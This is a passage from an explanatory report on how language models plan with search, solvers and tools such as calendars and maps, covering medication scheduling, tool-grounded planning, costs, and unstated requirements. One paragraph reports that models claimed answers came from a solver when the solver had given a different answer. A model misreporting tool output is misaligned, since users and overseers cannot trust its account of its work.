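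The search solved 130 of 148 problems within ten minutes each using heuristics from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 114 using heuristics from GPT-5.1, and 41 using the best conventional heuristic. A simple hand-written heuristic in the same program solved only 24, so faster code does not explain the difference. The system handled up to 28 drugs, up from seven in earlier work. However, the extra drugs in the larger problems were slightly altered versions of existing ones, and the data came from rodents or simulations. The results show that the search is fast, but Vernik and colleagues have not tested clinically whether a patient could safely follow its plans.

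### Clocks, calendars and maps

Even a perfect search needs correct facts. A clock supplies the current time, a calendar supplies existing appointments, and a map supplies routes and travel times. These tools can have gaps. For example, a calendar contains only what people have entered.

A model with access to a tool may not use it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let agents choose freely between inspecting the situation and acting, advised them to check when unsure, and warned them that an impossible action would end the run. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

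Models can also report results from a tool they never ran. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models presented answers as a solver's output when the solver gave a different answer.

Using a tool does not reliably prevent these errors either. When a tool supplied the elapsed time, agents reported it almost exactly, but some models that had checked the date still treated a past appointment as upcoming. In *TREK*, the agent that looked up travel times most often also broke the travel-time rule most often.

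One solution is to have a program decide which lookups a plan needs. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) builds a planning problem from the descriptions of the available tools. A weather forecast, for example, requires coordinates and a date, so the planner schedules a city lookup and a date lookup first. Before each call, a program checks that every input came from the conversation or an earlier result. The method beat an ordinary tool-using agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 percentage points.

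The checks before a call cannot detect a value that belongs to the wrong item. If an agent requests the forecast for Nice using the coordinates of Paris, the call goes ahead because the coordinates have a valid source. A language model reviews the result afterwards, which is too late if the call booked a hotel in the wrong city. People must also write some rules by hand, such as that sending a message requires a phone signal.

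### Time, computation and manual work

These methods cost very different amounts to set up and run:

| Method | Computation | What people have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step self-review, Bohnet and colleagues | about 6 model calls per problem, or 14 with five votes on each review | the rules for each action |
| Checker and revision, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* | up to 10 rounds | a checker for each kind of constraint |
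| SDDL | one model call and up to 4 minutes of solving | the language and about 730 lines of code to process it |
| Medication search, Vernik and colleagues | about 5 cents and a minute or less per heuristic, with up to 10 minutes per problem | the drug model, safety limits and goals |

Using more computation does not guarantee better plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several partial plans and scores them itself. This method used about 22 times as many tokens as a single answer and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

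Manual work is often the larger burden, but people can reuse it, so a hospital that makes a new roster every month could justify writing its rules for a solver. A family planning one holiday probably could not, but it may be enough for them to use a model that reasons before it answers and check the plan against a map and the opening hours.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

No checker can enforce a condition it does not contain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two reasons a program can pass every check, even a machine-checked proof, and still fail. One is a requirement gap, which is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The other is a model gap, which is a difference between the world and the version of it used in testing.

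Both kinds of gap can occur in the care plan. The false driving time is a model gap, which a map could close. A requirement gap would arise if the patient had to eat before the appointment and nobody had mentioned it. A better map would not help, because the stated requirements would still not include a meal.

Solvers can make missing requirements more harmful. A language model that plans a renovation might leave a day for the plaster to dry because decorating guides recommend it, even if the request does not mention drying. A solver minimizing the total time will remove any delay that no constraint requires.

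Models may be more useful for listing the conditions a plan must meet than for judging plans. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using them to fill in incomplete requests, with people checking the additions. A model asked what a renovation plan needs might list drying time, ventilation and access for the painters. The owner would still have to add that the dog cannot be in the house while the paint is wet.
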